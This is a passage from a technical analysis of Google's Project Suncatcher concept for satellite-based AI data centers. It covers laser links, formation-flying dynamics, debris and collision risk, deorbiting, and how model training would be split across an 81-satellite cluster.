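Such mirrors matter because vibration already limits links in service. In 2025, SpaceX made its satellites vibrate less to raise the throughput of their lasers, according to de Selding in *Starlink*. This supports the argument in *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) that pointing and acquisition (the process by which two terminals find each other) limit existing links more than transmitter power does. It is also compatible with Google's emphasis on received power, since a badly aimed beam delivers less light.

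If Google's satellites keep facing the Sun, the direction from one satellite to its neighbor would swing about 20 degrees to either side, twice in each orbit, according to the standard equations of orbital motion. At its fastest, the direction would change by about 1,000 microradians per second, so a telescope that stopped tracking would lose its target within a few hundredths of a second. Because the motion is smooth and predictable, a slowly turning mount can follow it while the fast mirror corrects for vibration.

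Google's satellites can aim their lasers straight at each other because satellites in a cluster drift past each other at only about 20 centimeters per second, and their light arrives in less than a microsecond. When two distant satellites cross paths at several kilometers per second, each has to aim at the place where the other will be when the light arrives. This correction can reach 50 microradians, which is more than the radius of the beam.

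### Finding the other satellite

Before two satellites can exchange data, each has to locate the other's telescope. One usually sweeps its beam over the area where the other should be. When the second satellite detects the light, it sends its own beam back, and both refine their aim until the fast mirrors can take over the pointing.

Short distances also make it easier for the beam to find the neighboring satellite. A satellite's star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars, typically has an error of about 50 microradians. That error would put the beam 250 meters off target at a distance of 5,000 kilometers, far enough for its spot to miss the other satellite, but only one centimeter off at 200 meters. The neighbor's position may be uncertain by another ten centimeters or so, and heat may bend the telescope's mounting slightly, but the beam still has to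 sweep only a small area.

*Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* describes satellites that repeatedly move in and out of contact, so their laser links lose part of each contact to acquisition, when the satellites find and aim at each other. The design also includes a slow radio channel, of 1 to 100 megabits per second, for traffic that should not depend on precise aim. Google's satellites keep the same neighbors, so they would need to find them only once unless something interrupts the link. A radio channel would also be useful to them, because two satellites that lost their laser link could exchange positions by radio and try again.

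How often a laser link drops out matters more than how long each interruption lasts. Li and colleagues found that AI software on the ground is written for connections that never drop out. In a satellite cluster, a thruster firing, a maneuver to avoid debris or glare from the Sun could break a link, and every chip that needs data from the other side would have to wait.

Satellites now routinely use laser links over long distances. During the April 2025 power outage in Spain and Portugal, Starlink's satellites used theirs to send traffic to ground stations elsewhere in Europe, according to Starlink's *Progress 2025*. Smaller operators are now buying terminals instead of developing them. *Capella Validates Mynaric Optical Terminal on Latest SAR Satellite* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the radar-imaging company Capella Space validated the first optical terminal it had flown, made by Mynaric, on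 its newest satellite. SpaceX also sells its terminals to builders of other spacecraft, according to New Space Economy. These products show that satellites can find and track each other dependably, but they do not demonstrate terabit speeds or arrays of parallel beams.

### What the terminals would weigh and consume

A laser terminal consists of a telescope, its mount and mirrors, and the electronics. In 2008 the German satellite TerraSAR-X exchanged 5.6 gigabits per second with an American satellite about 5,000 kilometers away. TerraSAR-X's terminal weighed about 35 kilograms and drew about 120 watts. Four of them would weigh about 140 kilograms, about a quarter as much as the 575-kilogram Starlink satellite that Google uses as a stand-in. Newer terminals are lighter, and Starlink satellites carry three.

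Google's terminals could do without the 5-watt amplifier used in long-range terminals, which takes tens of watts of electricity to run. In the near field, almost all the light reaches the receiver, so the sender would need only about half a milliwatt for 24 colors, even after losing half the light.

The transceivers are a bigger burden. A 400-gigabit transceiver of this type draws roughly 20 watts in a data center, so 24 of them draw about 480 watts at each end of a link. A satellite in the middle of the grid has four direct neighbors, so with one beam to each, its transceivers would need about 1.9 kilowatts, or 7% of the 28 kilowatts that the Starlink satellite generates. With four beams to each neighbor, they would need 7.7 kilowatts, more than a quarter of the supply, and with sixteen they would need 31 kilowatts, more than the satellite generates.

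A small satellite, then, would run short of power before its optics reached their limit. Google could use more efficient transceivers, and it probably does not need all 16 beams. If a satellite carries 60 TPUs, four beams to a neighbor would give each chip 640 gigabits per second, comparable to the hundreds of gigabits per second that Google's chips get on the ground.

### Which satellites to connect

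Fast links between neighbors are not enough to make the whole network fast, because data for a distant satellite in the square grid has to pass through all the satellites on the way. A line just beside the middle of the 81-satellite grid cuts only nine links between direct neighbors. With one beam per link, the 35 satellites on the smaller side would share 86 terabits per second to the rest of the cluster, or about 2.5 terabits per second each.

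In *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology conclude that a simple mesh is unsuitable for clusters of more than a few dozen satellites, because the paths get too long and traffic becomes congested near the center. When a flat cluster has four times as many satellites, the average path is twice as long, and the capacity between the cluster's two halves only doubles.

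The proposed design copies the Clos network, an arrangement common in data centers on the ground. Some satellites would carry mainly switches, with many laser links each, and the others would carry the AI chips. Each satellite with chips would connect to two switches, which would connect to another layer of switches, so data could take many equally good routes and no single link would become a bottleneck.

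Such a network needs links across the whole cluster, which other satellites might block. Pénot and Balakrishnan simulated a full orbit for two cluster layouts of their own to find pairs of satellites that always have a clear line of sight to each other. They then used a computer to assign each place in the network to a satellite. For networks with at least three layers, it found a workable assignment in every case they tried. These cases covered 4 to 12 links per switch, cluster radii from 500 meters to 2 kilometers, and satellites up to 30 meters across.

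The switches take up room that could go to AI chips. By the paper's formulas, a three-layer network of 81 satellites needs switches with 16 links each, and about two dozen of the satellites would serve as switches. Some links would also be much longer than those between neighbors. A beam crossing most of the cluster travels more than 1.25 kilometers, too far for even the 2 × 2 array in a 10-centimeter opening. Google would have to choose between very fast links to the nearest satellites and slower links that reach across the cluster, or combine the two.

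In one alternative layout, the whole cluster rotates like a solid disk, so the distances between satellites stay constant instead of changing as they do in Google's grid. If the satellites turned with the disk, each telescope could point in a nearly fixed direction, but the solar panels would have to swivel to keep facing the Sun.

### Links between clusters

If the 440 or so clusters needed for a gigawatt were spaced evenly around a single orbit at 650 kilometers, they would be about 100 kilometers apart. At that distance, a 10-centimeter telescope would receive about 4 milliwatts, 16 times the power that 24 colors require.

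Over 100 kilometers, a single telescope can no longer carry several separate beams, but each satellite could link to its own partner in the next cluster. Each beam would arrive as a spot about 4 meters wide, and neighboring satellites are at least 100 meters apart, so the links would not interfere with one another. Together, 81 such links would carry nearly 780 terabits per second. Each link would need its own 5-watt amplifier and a more precisely aimed telescope, so Google might equip only some of the satellites for this.

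The delay would be harder to reduce. Light takes a third of a millisecond to reach the next cluster, about 500 times as long as it takes to cross 200 meters. It takes more than 70 milliseconds to reach the far side of the orbit, plus the time each cluster along the way takes to relay the data.

Clusters at different altitudes would also drift apart. A ring of clusters 10 kilometers higher moves slightly more slowly and falls behind by about 94 kilometers in each orbit. Since clusters in a ring are about 100 kilometers apart, each would have to link to a new cluster in the other ring roughly every hour and a half. Links within a ring could be permanent, but links between rings would again depend on the scheduled contacts that Li and colleagues consider unsuitable for tightly coordinated AI work.

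Existing networks could carry less demanding traffic. The University of Pennsylvania's tether design would connect its data centers directly by laser or send data through Starlink. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that a 20-megawatt center answering users' questions would exchange at most 10 to 20 terabits per second with the ground, and usually far less. Starcloud has also turned to Starlink's lasers, Converge Digest reported in May 2026. But at the Pennsylvania design's figure of 100 gigabits per second per Starlink laser, replacing one of Google's single-beam links would take 96 lasers.

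## Keeping satellites 100 to 200 meters apart

Laser links with many parallel beams need neighboring satellites to stay within a few hundred meters of each other for years. If two satellites take exactly the same time to orbit the Earth, gravity brings them back to the same relative positions after every orbit, without any fuel. They need thrusters only to correct for small forces that disturb their orbits, and for emergencies.

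### Why neighbors circle each other

The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends on the size of its orbit but not on the shape. Suppose one satellite follows a circle with a radius of 7,028 kilometers, about 650 kilometers above the ground. A second follows an orbit of the same size that is slightly stretched, so that it passes 100 meters below the circle on one side of the Earth and 100 meters above it on the other. The second satellite moves slightly faster when it is low and slower when it is high. Seen from the first satellite, it pulls ahead, falls behind, and returns to where it started after one orbit, having made a loop around the first.

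Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start their design from the Hill-Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which describe this motion for distances much smaller than the orbit. Here x is the neighbor's height above the reference satellite, y is its distance ahead, and z is its distance to the side, out of the orbital plane. One prime marks a speed and two mark an acceleration. The angular speed n is 2π divided by the orbital period of about 98 minutes.

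x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′

y″ = −2nx′

z″ = −n²z

The 3n²x term arises because gravity weakens with height while the outward push of the circular motion grows. The 2n terms arise because x and y are measured in a frame that turns with the orbit, so the path of anything moving within that frame appears to bend. Sideways motion is independent of motion in x and y, and swings back and forth once per orbit, like a pendulum.

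Most solutions of these equations drift away along the orbit. The neighbor stays only if its forward speed and its height satisfy y′ = −2nx. For a loop centered on the reference satellite, the solution is then

x = ρ sin(nt + α)

y = 2ρ cos(nt + α)

z = ζ sin(nt + β)

where t is time, ρ and ζ are the sizes of the vertical and sideways swings, and α and β set the starting points. In Google's flat cluster, ζ is zero. A neighbor 100 meters below the reference satellite gains on it at 21 centimeters per second, and by the time it has risen to the same height it is 200 meters ahead. The loop is therefore an ellipse twice as long as it is high, whatever its size.

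With ρ = 100 meters, the distance between the two satellites is

d = 100 m × √(1 + 3 cos²(nt + α))

The distance between two neighboring satellites is 200 meters when one is straight ahead of the other and 100 meters when one is directly above the other, so it shrinks and grows twice per orbit.

The neighbor goes around its loop in the opposite direction to the frame's rotation, so the two rotations nearly cancel. Measured against the stars, the direction to the neighbor stays within 19.5 degrees of its average (the angle whose tangent is √2/4). Each laser terminal has to follow this slow swing to stay linked to the same satellite.

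Each of the 81 satellites follows a separate loop around the cluster's center. The outermost ones move up to 500 meters above and below the center and up to one kilometer ahead of and behind it. The calculated distance between diagonal neighbors in the grid ranges from 141 to 283 meters. The software company a.i. solutions reproduced the pattern in its flight-dynamics program but published no figures for how far the satellites drift when other forces act on them.

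### How quickly an error grows

By Kepler's third law, the period of an orbit grows with the power 3/2 of its size a. If a satellite's orbit is too large by a small amount δ, each trip takes longer by the fraction 1.5 δ/a. Over one orbit, whose length is 2πa, the satellite falls behind by

2πa × 1.5 δ/a = 3πδ

An error of one meter in 7,028 kilometers causes a drift of 9.4 meters per orbit. At 14.7 orbits a day, the drift reaches about 140 meters in a day, which is more than the smallest gap between neighboring satellites.

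Errors in speed are just as troublesome. A satellite moving forward one millimeter per second too fast is on an orbit 1.9 meters too large and drifts about 18 meters per orbit. The same error sideways makes it swing by less than a meter, without drifting. Measuring a forward error is harder than correcting it, which takes a speed change of no more than one millimeter per second from the thrusters.

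### The Earth's bulge

Earth's bulge at the equator, which keeps the dawn-dusk orbit facing the Sun, also distorts the loops. Engineers call the bulge's effect on an orbit J2. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that changing the loop's proportions from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 compensates for most of the distortion. For the outermost satellites, this change adds less than two meters to a vertical swing of 500 meters.

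Correcting what remains would take less than 3 meters per second of delta-v a year for each kilometer of distance from the reference orbit. Delta-v is the total change in speed that a satellite's thrusters deliver, and it measures how much fuel the satellite needs. A satellite at the edge of the example cluster would need less than 15 meters per second over five years.

Google's researchers call the calculation "simplistic". An averaged solution in *System Design Framework for Distributed Space Antennas Using Electromagnetic Formation Flight* (2026) implies a much smaller adjustment for this orbit, to about 2:1.0006. The averaging smooths out changes within each orbit, which may explain the difference. Either adjustment is easy to make because it only changes where each satellite starts.

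The low fuel figure depends on keeping all the satellites in one orbital plane, because Earth's equatorial bulge turns the planes of orbits with different tilts at different rates. If a neighbor's orbit were tilted just enough to carry it 100 meters to either side, its plane would drift another 12 meters away each day, by the standard formula. Preventing that drift would take about 5 meters per second of velocity change a year. For a sideways swing of one kilometer, it would take 47 meters per second a year.

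### Air and sunlight

The air at 650 kilometers is more than ten trillion times thinner than at sea level, but it still slows satellites down. In a dawn-dusk orbit, panels that face the Sun travel roughly edge-on, which reduces drag. If a satellite with the 575-kilogram mass of Google's Starlink stand-in presented 10 square meters to the air, it would lose about 2.5 meters per second a year to drag at typical air density.

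Drag slows all the satellites together, so it disturbs the formation only when some experience more drag than others. If one satellite has 1% more drag than its neighbor, perhaps because it flies at a slightly different angle, it sinks a little, speeds up and ends the day 9 meters ahead. The gap grows with the square of time, so after two days it is about 35 meters.

Solar activity makes the air's density hard to predict. In 2008 and 2009, when the sun was quiet, the operators of the German radar satellite TerraSAR-X, which flies lower than Suncatcher's satellites would, corrected its orbit by about 1 centimeter per second every 10 to 14 days. For the solar maximum, they expected to need 4 to 5 centimeters per second every two days, roughly 25 times as much per day.

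Drag can also replace some of the fuel. *Closed-form Optimal Solutions for Propulsive-Differential Drag Control of Spacecraft Swarms* (2026) describes satellites that turn to change their drag and use thrusters for the rest of each maneuver. Drag alone controls satellites poorly because it is weak and uncertain, and it acts in only one direction. Google's satellites would also lose some power whenever they tilted their panels away from the Sun. Sunlight pushes on the panels about ten times as hard as the air does, but nearly equally on identical satellites.

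### What pairs of satellites have done

Several pairs of satellites have flown this close together, but no cluster of dozens has. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew TerraSAR-X and its twin TanDEM-X as one radar instrument for more than a decade, typically 200 to 500 meters apart perpendicular to the direction of flight. DLR set a minimum of 150 meters for this separation to avoid a collision.

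The Canadian satellites CanX-4 and CanX-5 came closer to Google's conditions in 2014, according to Roth, Risi and Zee's *Flight Results from the CanX-4 and CanX-5 Formation Flying Mission*. Each weighed about 6.5 kilograms. CanX-5 flew four planned paths around CanX-4, ranging from 50 meters to one kilometer in size, and held each for 11 orbits of Earth. Both satellites carried GPS receivers, and software compared the phase of the radio waves reaching them to work out their relative position to within centimeters. CanX-5 could compute a new correction every 75 seconds and usually stayed within a meter of its path.

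On the first attempt it managed this only 88% of the time. The software kept turning the satellites to prepare for corrections too small for the thrusters to make, and these turns pointed their GPS antennas away from the sky. Later, on a path with sideways motion, CanX-5 had a constant error in height. Roth and colleagues attribute the error mainly to J2, which the controller's model left out.

The fuel figures are more important for Google. Once settled, CanX-5 used between 1.15 and 3.4 centimeters per second per orbit, which would add up to roughly 60 to 180 meters per second a year. Google's estimate for a satellite one kilometer from the center is less than 3 meters per second a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Google's covers only the effect of Earth's bulge, while much of the fuel on CanX-5 went into correcting errors caused by imperfect speed measurements.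 Roth and colleagues found that one formation used less than half the predicted fuel because the speed estimates were better than expected.

Google's satellites could save fuel by tolerating errors of several meters. But even at the Canadian rate, a 575-kilogram satellite with efficient electric thrusters would need only about 9 to 26 kilograms of propellant for five years. With cold-gas thrusters like those on CanX-5, propellant would take up half the satellite's mass at the lower rate. CanX-5 also had thrusters on only one side, so it had to turn before each burn. Turning this way in Google's cluster would point a satellite's solar panels away from the Sun and might break its laser links, so each satellite needs thrusters pointing in several directions.

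Frequent burns also make it harder to measure position. One of the two satellites in Sweden's PRISMA mission flew an inspection path with an error of about half a meter while making around 50 maneuvers per orbit. The number of maneuvers limited the accuracy of its navigation (Montenbruck, 2012).

Proba-3, a pair of spacecraft operated by the European Space Agency (ESA), holds the record for precision. The two fly about 150 meters apart so that one blocks the Sun for the other's telescope. They held their relative position to within millimeters for several hours without help from the ground, according to ESA's *Proba-3 achieves precise formation flying* (2025). A camera on one tracks flashing lights on the other. But Proba-3 holds this formation only on the high part of a very elongated orbit, up to 60,000 kilometers from the Earth. This is because forces that act more strongly on one spacecraft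 push the pair apart, and correcting for them takes propellant, according to ESA's *Proba 3 Frequently Asked Questions*. Those forces are much stronger in low orbit.

| Formation | Satellites | Distance | Precision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanDEM-X and TerraSAR-X | 2 | typically 200 to 500 m across the flight direction | at least 150 m kept clear | years |
| CanX-4 and CanX-5 | 2 | 50 m to 1 km | usually within 1 m | 11 orbits per formation |
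| Proba-3 | 2 | about 150 m | millimeters | hours at a time |
| Google's example cluster | 81 | 100 to 200 m between neighbors | no published figure | 5 years |

Flying satellites this close together and controlling their positions precisely are thus the least doubtful parts of Google's plan. Coordinating so many satellites is more doubtful, because going from 2 to 81 raises the number of pairs that could collide from one to 3,240, and a satellite that moves to avoid one neighbor may approach another.

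### A controller trained in simulation

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose developing the control software with the methods used to train AI models. A simulation would compute how all the satellites move in response to thruster commands. A score would add up the time the cluster spends in bad configurations, such as when two satellites are too close together. The program would then work backward through the simulation to calculate how each adjustable setting of the controller affected the score, change the settings slightly to lower the score, and repeat. Engineers call such a simulation differentiable because the program can calculate these effects directly instead of finding them by trial and error.

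The approach suits a cluster because it can evaluate a command by its effect on all 81 satellites at once. The controller could also include a learned part, perhaps one that predicts drag. But the approach depends on an accurate simulation. Google's researchers warn that any force missing from the control model will show up as unexpected drift, which takes fuel to correct. Something close to this happened on CanX-5. The arithmetic must also be precise, because computing a position to the centimeter on an orbit thousands of kilometers wide takes at least nine correct digits.

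Google has published no results from such a controller. It has not said how it would prove that a trained controller is safe in situations absent from the simulation, such as a thruster stuck open. A simple backup that overrides the controller whenever two satellites get too close would reduce the risk.

### Fitting in more satellites

The number of satellites grows only with the square of the cluster's radius, so doubling the radius of Google's layout to two kilometers would make room for 317 satellites instead of 81. It would also double the fuel that satellites at the cluster's edge need to counter the effect of Earth's bulge.

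Pénot and Balakrishnan calculated that a different flat layout could fit 367 satellites into the one-kilometer radius. Google's layout fits fewer because its loops cover an ellipse that fills only half of the circle. Neighbors that come within 100 meters at one moment have to be 200 meters apart at another, which halves the number again, and the square grid wastes a little more space. Tilting the cluster's plane by 60 degrees to the orbit turns the ellipses into circles. The cluster then rotates like a solid disk, so a hexagonal grid can fill the whole circle.

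The calculation assumes orbits undisturbed by the bulge. In a disk tilted like this, satellites at the edge swing up to 866 meters sideways. By the standard formula, the worst-placed ones would need to change their velocity by a total of about 40 meters per second each year to stay in position. Electric thrusters could do that, but it is more than ten times Google's figure. Satellites wider than about 38 meters would also begin to shade each other, compared with a threshold of 100 meters in Google's layout.

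Pénot and Balakrishnan also stacked tilted planes into a three-dimensional cluster, in which the number of satellites grows with the cube of the radius. It holds more satellites than their flat disk once the radius exceeds about 13.5 times the minimum distance. This is compatible with the Google researchers' statement that growth faster than the square of the radius would generally require forces other than gravity, such as the magnetic ones studied in *Power-Efficiency and Scalability Analysis of Magnetically-Actuated Satellite Swarms via Convex Optimization* (2026), because their statement concerns sunlight. A thicker cluster has room for more satellites but does not intercept a wider beam of light, and in the three-dimensional design satellites begin to shade one another when they are just 6 meters across.

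### When a satellite goes dead

A fault can cause operators to lose a formation satellite, as happened with one of the two Proba-3 spacecraft in February 2026. The spacecraft lost its orientation, its solar panel turned away from the Sun, its battery ran down, and it stopped transmitting. The pair was about four kilometers apart and not flying in formation at the time (ESA, 2026). The spacecraft drifted away, and ESA searched for it with telescopes and radar on the ground. Controllers recovered it in March, and in June it made its first successful formation flight since the fault (ESA, 2026).

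In Google's cluster, the nearest neighbor would be 100 to 200 meters away instead of four kilometers. If a satellite died and began to tumble, its 105 square meters of panels would no longer stay edge-on to the air. On average, about half that area would face the airflow, and at typical air density the extra drag would push the satellite 100 meters out of place in about four hours. If no other satellite moved, it could travel through the rest of the cluster in less than a day.

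Satellites in the cluster pass each other at tens of centimeters per second, and those at opposite edges move at most about two meters per second relative to each other. A collision at that speed could crack solar cells or break a telescope, but it would not shatter a satellite. Four hours should be enough for the neighbors of a dead satellite to get out of its way, if they can see it. The dead satellite would not be reporting its position, so they would need cameras or lasers to track it.

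### Passive safety

Engineers call a formation passively safe if its satellites miss each other even when nobody controls them. An uncontrolled satellite drifts mainly along its orbit, so the safest assumption is that it could end up at any distance ahead or behind. To be passively safe, it must therefore always be separated from its neighbors in height or to the side. Google's flat cluster does not meet this condition, because its satellites have no sideways separation and any two of them are at the same height twice per orbit.

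The two TanDEM-X satellites avoid colliding by keeping their sideways and vertical swings a quarter of an orbit out of step. *Formation Flying for Along-Track Interferometric Oceanography* describes how the sideways distance between them is greatest over the equator and the vertical distance is greatest near the poles. One satellite winds around the other's path in a helix, so the two would miss each other even if one drifted past. *Satellite Relative Motion Modeling and Estimation via Nodal Elements* (2020) confirms that this timing gives the largest safety margin, and *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems* (2022) extends this kind of passive safety to whole swarms.

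Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention that they could add such a swing but do not work it out. The equations above imply that if every satellite swung sideways as far as it does vertically, a quarter of an orbit out of step, all 81 would lie in a plane tilted by about 27 degrees along the direction of flight. Seen from directly behind, neighbors would circle each other at a constant distance of 100 meters, and a satellite drifting along its orbit would miss all the others by at least that much. Direct neighbors would be at most 224 meters apart, a distance the laser links could easily cover.

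Earth's equatorial bulge shifts the timing of the satellites' vertical swing by about 3 degrees a day relative to their sideways swing. Without corrections, the cluster would lose its protection from dead satellites within four weeks. Keeping the timing right and the orbital planes together would require velocity changes totaling about 30 meters per second a year for the worst-placed satellites. With electric thrusters, a 575-kilogram satellite would need only a small amount of propellant for this, less than 5 kilograms over five years.

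The denser layouts lack this protection. In the 367-satellite disk, the vertical and sideways distances between two satellites reach zero at the same moment. CanX-5 flew two paths with the same weakness, and Roth and colleagues warned that it and its partner satellite could collide within a few orbits if control stopped. They had emergency maneuvers ready to send during every ground contact but never needed them. In the three-dimensional cluster, satellites in different layers can follow each other along the same path, so one that drifted could run into the next.

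### The debris critique and Google's answer

SatNews reported in January 2026 that "industry analysis" had underscored the problem of debris for Project Suncatcher, but did not say whose. The points match those in an article that Mojtaba Akhavan-Tafti, a space scientist at the University of Michigan, published in The Conversation on 3 December 2025. The U-M Space Institute's *Google's Proposed Data Center in Orbit Will Face Issues With Space Debris* (2025) lists the original, and Fortune republished it the same day.

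In *Google's plan to put data centers in the sky*, Akhavan-Tafti (2025) argues that sun-synchronous orbits are the most congested part of low Earth orbit. Radar and telescopes track more than 40,000 objects larger than a softball, but these are less than 1% of the objects that could destroy a satellite. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) cites an ESA estimate of more than a million objects between 1 and 10 centimeters. Akhavan-Tafti writes that one impact could drive a satellite into its neighbors and start a cascade that destroys the cluster. The article calls for satellites that detect small debris themselves and move together to avoid it, and notes that Google's design does not include this.

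According to SatNews's headline, Google was addressing the risk, but the article contains no reply from the company. Its only quotation from Google is Pichai's remark about starting with small test satellites. The design paper comes closest to an answer. Its references show that Google revised it as late as June 2026, months after the critique. The paper lists avoiding debris among the practical considerations, says that the flight-control model would keep the satellites from colliding, and argues that one large structure would have more trouble dodging debris. It does not estimate how often debris would hit the cluster or what would happen after a hit.

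Parts of the critique are too pessimistic. Akhavan-Tafti writes that Suncatcher would encounter debris larger than a grain of sand every five seconds, which is plausible only as a count of everything that crosses the two-kilometer circle around the cluster. The panels of 81 Starlink-like satellites would fill less than 0.3% of that circle, so debris would hit one of them about every half hour, usually a grain that leaves only a small pit.

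A chain reaction of satellites shattering each other is also unlikely. By a common rule of thumb, an impact breaks up a satellite completely if it delivers more than 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass, or 23 million joules for a 575-kilogram satellite. Half a kilogram of debris at 10 kilometers per second delivers that much. NASA's standard breakup model predicts that the satellite would then scatter about 30,000 fragments larger than a centimeter. But the fragments would move far more slowly than the debris that hit the satellite. Even a one-kilogram fragment moving at 200 meters per second carries about a thousandth of the energy needed to shatter a neighbor.

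A breakup could still badly damage neighboring satellites. Their panels lie in nearly the same plane, so mostly their edges would face the breakup. If each satellite exposed 10 square meters, roughly 15 of the larger fragments from a breakup in the middle of the cluster would hit other satellites on the way out. Any of those hits could disable a telescope or a thruster. The remaining fragments would cross the cluster's path again on later orbits. Akhavan-Tafti's conclusion that one hit could end the cluster's working life is therefore more convincing than the cascade scenario, and Google has not addressed that conclusion.

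### How a whole cluster would dodge

Satellites can avoid only the debris that someone tracks. Akhavan-Tafti reports that Starlink's satellites, more than 7,500 at the time, made 144,404 avoidance maneuvers in the first half of 2025, or about one per satellite every nine or ten days. If Google's satellites received warnings at the same rate and all the warnings were separate, the cluster would have to respond about eight times a day. The true number is probably lower, because one warning would often apply to the whole cluster.

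Moving one satellite at a time to avoid collisions could create new collision risks. *Averting `Gravity'* (2026) cites a study of Starlink's data in which one avoidance maneuver led to others within the constellation. In a cluster with gaps of 100 meters, one maneuver could lead to others within a single orbit.

Having all 81 satellites make the same burn at the same moment would be safer, because an equal change of speed leaves their relative positions almost unchanged. If the thrusters differed by 1% in a burn that shifts the cluster by two kilometers, the satellites would end up about 20 meters out of place relative to each other, which the formation control could correct. A satellite whose thruster failed to fire would be more dangerous, because the others would move past it. A tilted, passively safe cluster would offer some protection against that too.

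Avoiding collisions also depends on other operators. Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that SpaceX's proposed remedy for its growing number of maneuvers requires its rivals' cooperation. A severe solar storm could interrupt all avoidance maneuvers. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) introduces a measure of how soon a collision would become likely in low Earth orbit if all maneuvers stopped. The storm would also increase drag on Google's cluster, just when the satellites needed precise control to stay clear of each other.

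### Leaving orbit

The FCC requires operators to remove their satellites from low Earth orbit within five years of the end of the mission. At 650 kilometers, drag alone may not bring a dead satellite down in time. At typical air density, one like Google's stand-in would come down in about three years if it tumbled with its panels out, but would take about fifteen if it stayed edge-on. Both times would be longer if solar activity were low.

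Google would therefore need to reserve fuel for lowering each satellite's orbit. Going from 650 to 350 kilometers, where drag soon brings a satellite down, takes a velocity change of about 160 meters per second. That is more than ten times what a satellite at the cluster's edge needs to counter the effect of Earth's equatorial bulge for five years. With electric thrusters, the descent would still use only about 5 kilograms of propellant. The satellite would first have to leave the cluster without crossing its neighbors' paths, and then pass through the orbits of other constellations on its way down.

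Following the rule does not remove the danger. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) argues that many satellites awaiting disposal will be unable to maneuver, and that regulators rarely consider the combined risk of a whole constellation. A one-gigawatt system of about 36,000 satellites, each lasting five years, would retire about 7,200 a year, or 20 a day. If 1% of them failed before they could leave, each year would add 72 uncontrolled satellites near the remaining clusters.

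## What AI work a cluster could do

If Google can keep 81 satellites in formation with 24 to 60 TPUs on each, it will have a computer of about 2,000 to 5,000 chips. How much useful work the chips do depends on how engineers divide an AI model among them. Chips on the same satellite can exchange data over wires, but chips on different satellites have to share a few laser beams.

### Three ways to divide a model

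An example model has 100 billion weights in 80 layers. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Between layers, it represents each token as a list of 10,240 numbers, about 20 kilobytes in size.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model among several chips, which then have to combine their results. This usually takes two exchanges of data per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 exchanges to generate each token. Training needs 320 for each pass forward and back through the layers, because the chips also exchange data on the way back, when they calculate how each weight should change.

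Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. One chip might hold layers 1 to 20 and the next layers 21 to 40. Each chip passes on its result only after computing its last layer. The later chips sit idle until the first results reach them, so engineers split the work into many small batches that follow each other closely.

Data parallelism splits the training examples among groups of chips instead of splitting the model. Each group holds a complete copy of the weights. At the end of each round, the groups average their gradients, the numbers that determine how much to correct each weight. They exchange gradients for all 100 billion weights, however little text each group has processed.

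| Division | What crosses the network | How often | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer (tensor) | partial results | twice per layer, and in training twice more on the way back | 3.3 MB per token written, 6.6 MB per token in training |
| By layers (pipeline) | the result of a group of layers | once per boundary, and in training once more on the way back | 20 KB per token in each direction |
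| By data | gradients for all weights | once per round | 200 GB per copy of the model |

Large training runs combine these methods. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that engineers give the heaviest traffic the fastest links. Tensor parallelism stays inside a server, where chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. Pipeline and data parallelism run between servers, where links are roughly ten times slower. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, partly because the links inside its servers were slower than usual. In a satellite cluster, engineers following the same rule would keep tensor parallelism within each satellite and use the laser links for the other two methods.

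### What each chip would get

The newest TPUs on the ground have much faster links than the hundreds of gigabits per second per chip that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite. Google's specifications list 9.6 terabits per second, or 4.8 in each direction, for each chip of Ironwood, a TPU it put on general sale in November 2025. One network can link up to 9,216 of these chips at that speed. One of Suncatcher's planned laser beams would carry 9.6 terabits per second each way, as much as the links of two Ironwood chips.

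A satellite with one beam to each of four neighbors could send 38.4 terabits per second in total. If it carried 24 to 60 TPUs, each would get between 640 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second, roughly a seventh to a third of what an Ironwood chip has on the ground. With four beams to each neighbor, each chip would have at least as much bandwidth as on the ground if the satellite carried 24 TPUs, but only about half as much if it carried 60. The extra beams would also use more than a quarter of a small satellite's power.

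### Training within one cluster

To train on 81 satellites with data parallelism, Google would ideally fit a complete copy of the model on each one. Training takes about 12 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips also store a running record of earlier gradients, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 1.2 terabytes. Trillium, the TPU that Google has tested for radiation, has 32 gigabytes of fast memory per chip. A satellite with 60 chips would have 1.9 terabytes, enough for a full copy. With 24 chips per satellite, each copy would have to span two satellites.

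At two bytes per number, the gradients for 100 billion weights come to 1.6 terabits. Sending them takes 0.17 seconds over a 9.6-terabit-per-second link and 16 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second one. Light crosses the two-kilometer cluster in 6.7 microseconds, about 1/25,000 of the time the faster link takes to send the gradients, so distance adds almost no delay to this exchange.

Averaging the gradients takes longer than sending them once. In a common method, the satellites pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, and each satellite sends nearly twice the full amount. That takes about 0.33 seconds with Google's planned links and 32 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

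How much a third-of-a-second exchange slows training depends on how much text the satellites process between exchanges. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model in rounds of up to 16 million tokens. If 81 satellites shared such a round, each would process about 200,000 tokens. With the 100-billion-weight model, sixty Trillium chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take 5.4 seconds to do this, so the exchange would add about 6%. With 100-gigabit links, the exchange would take six times as long as the computing. In rounds of one million tokens, the computing would take only 0.34 seconds, so even with Google's links the chips would sit idle half the time unless they could compute and communicate at once.

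Tensor parallelism should stay within one satellite. If two satellites split every layer between them, each would have to send the other about 2.6 terabytes per round, which would take 2.2 seconds over one beam, based on the same figures. If each satellite held different layers instead, the transfer would take seven milliseconds.

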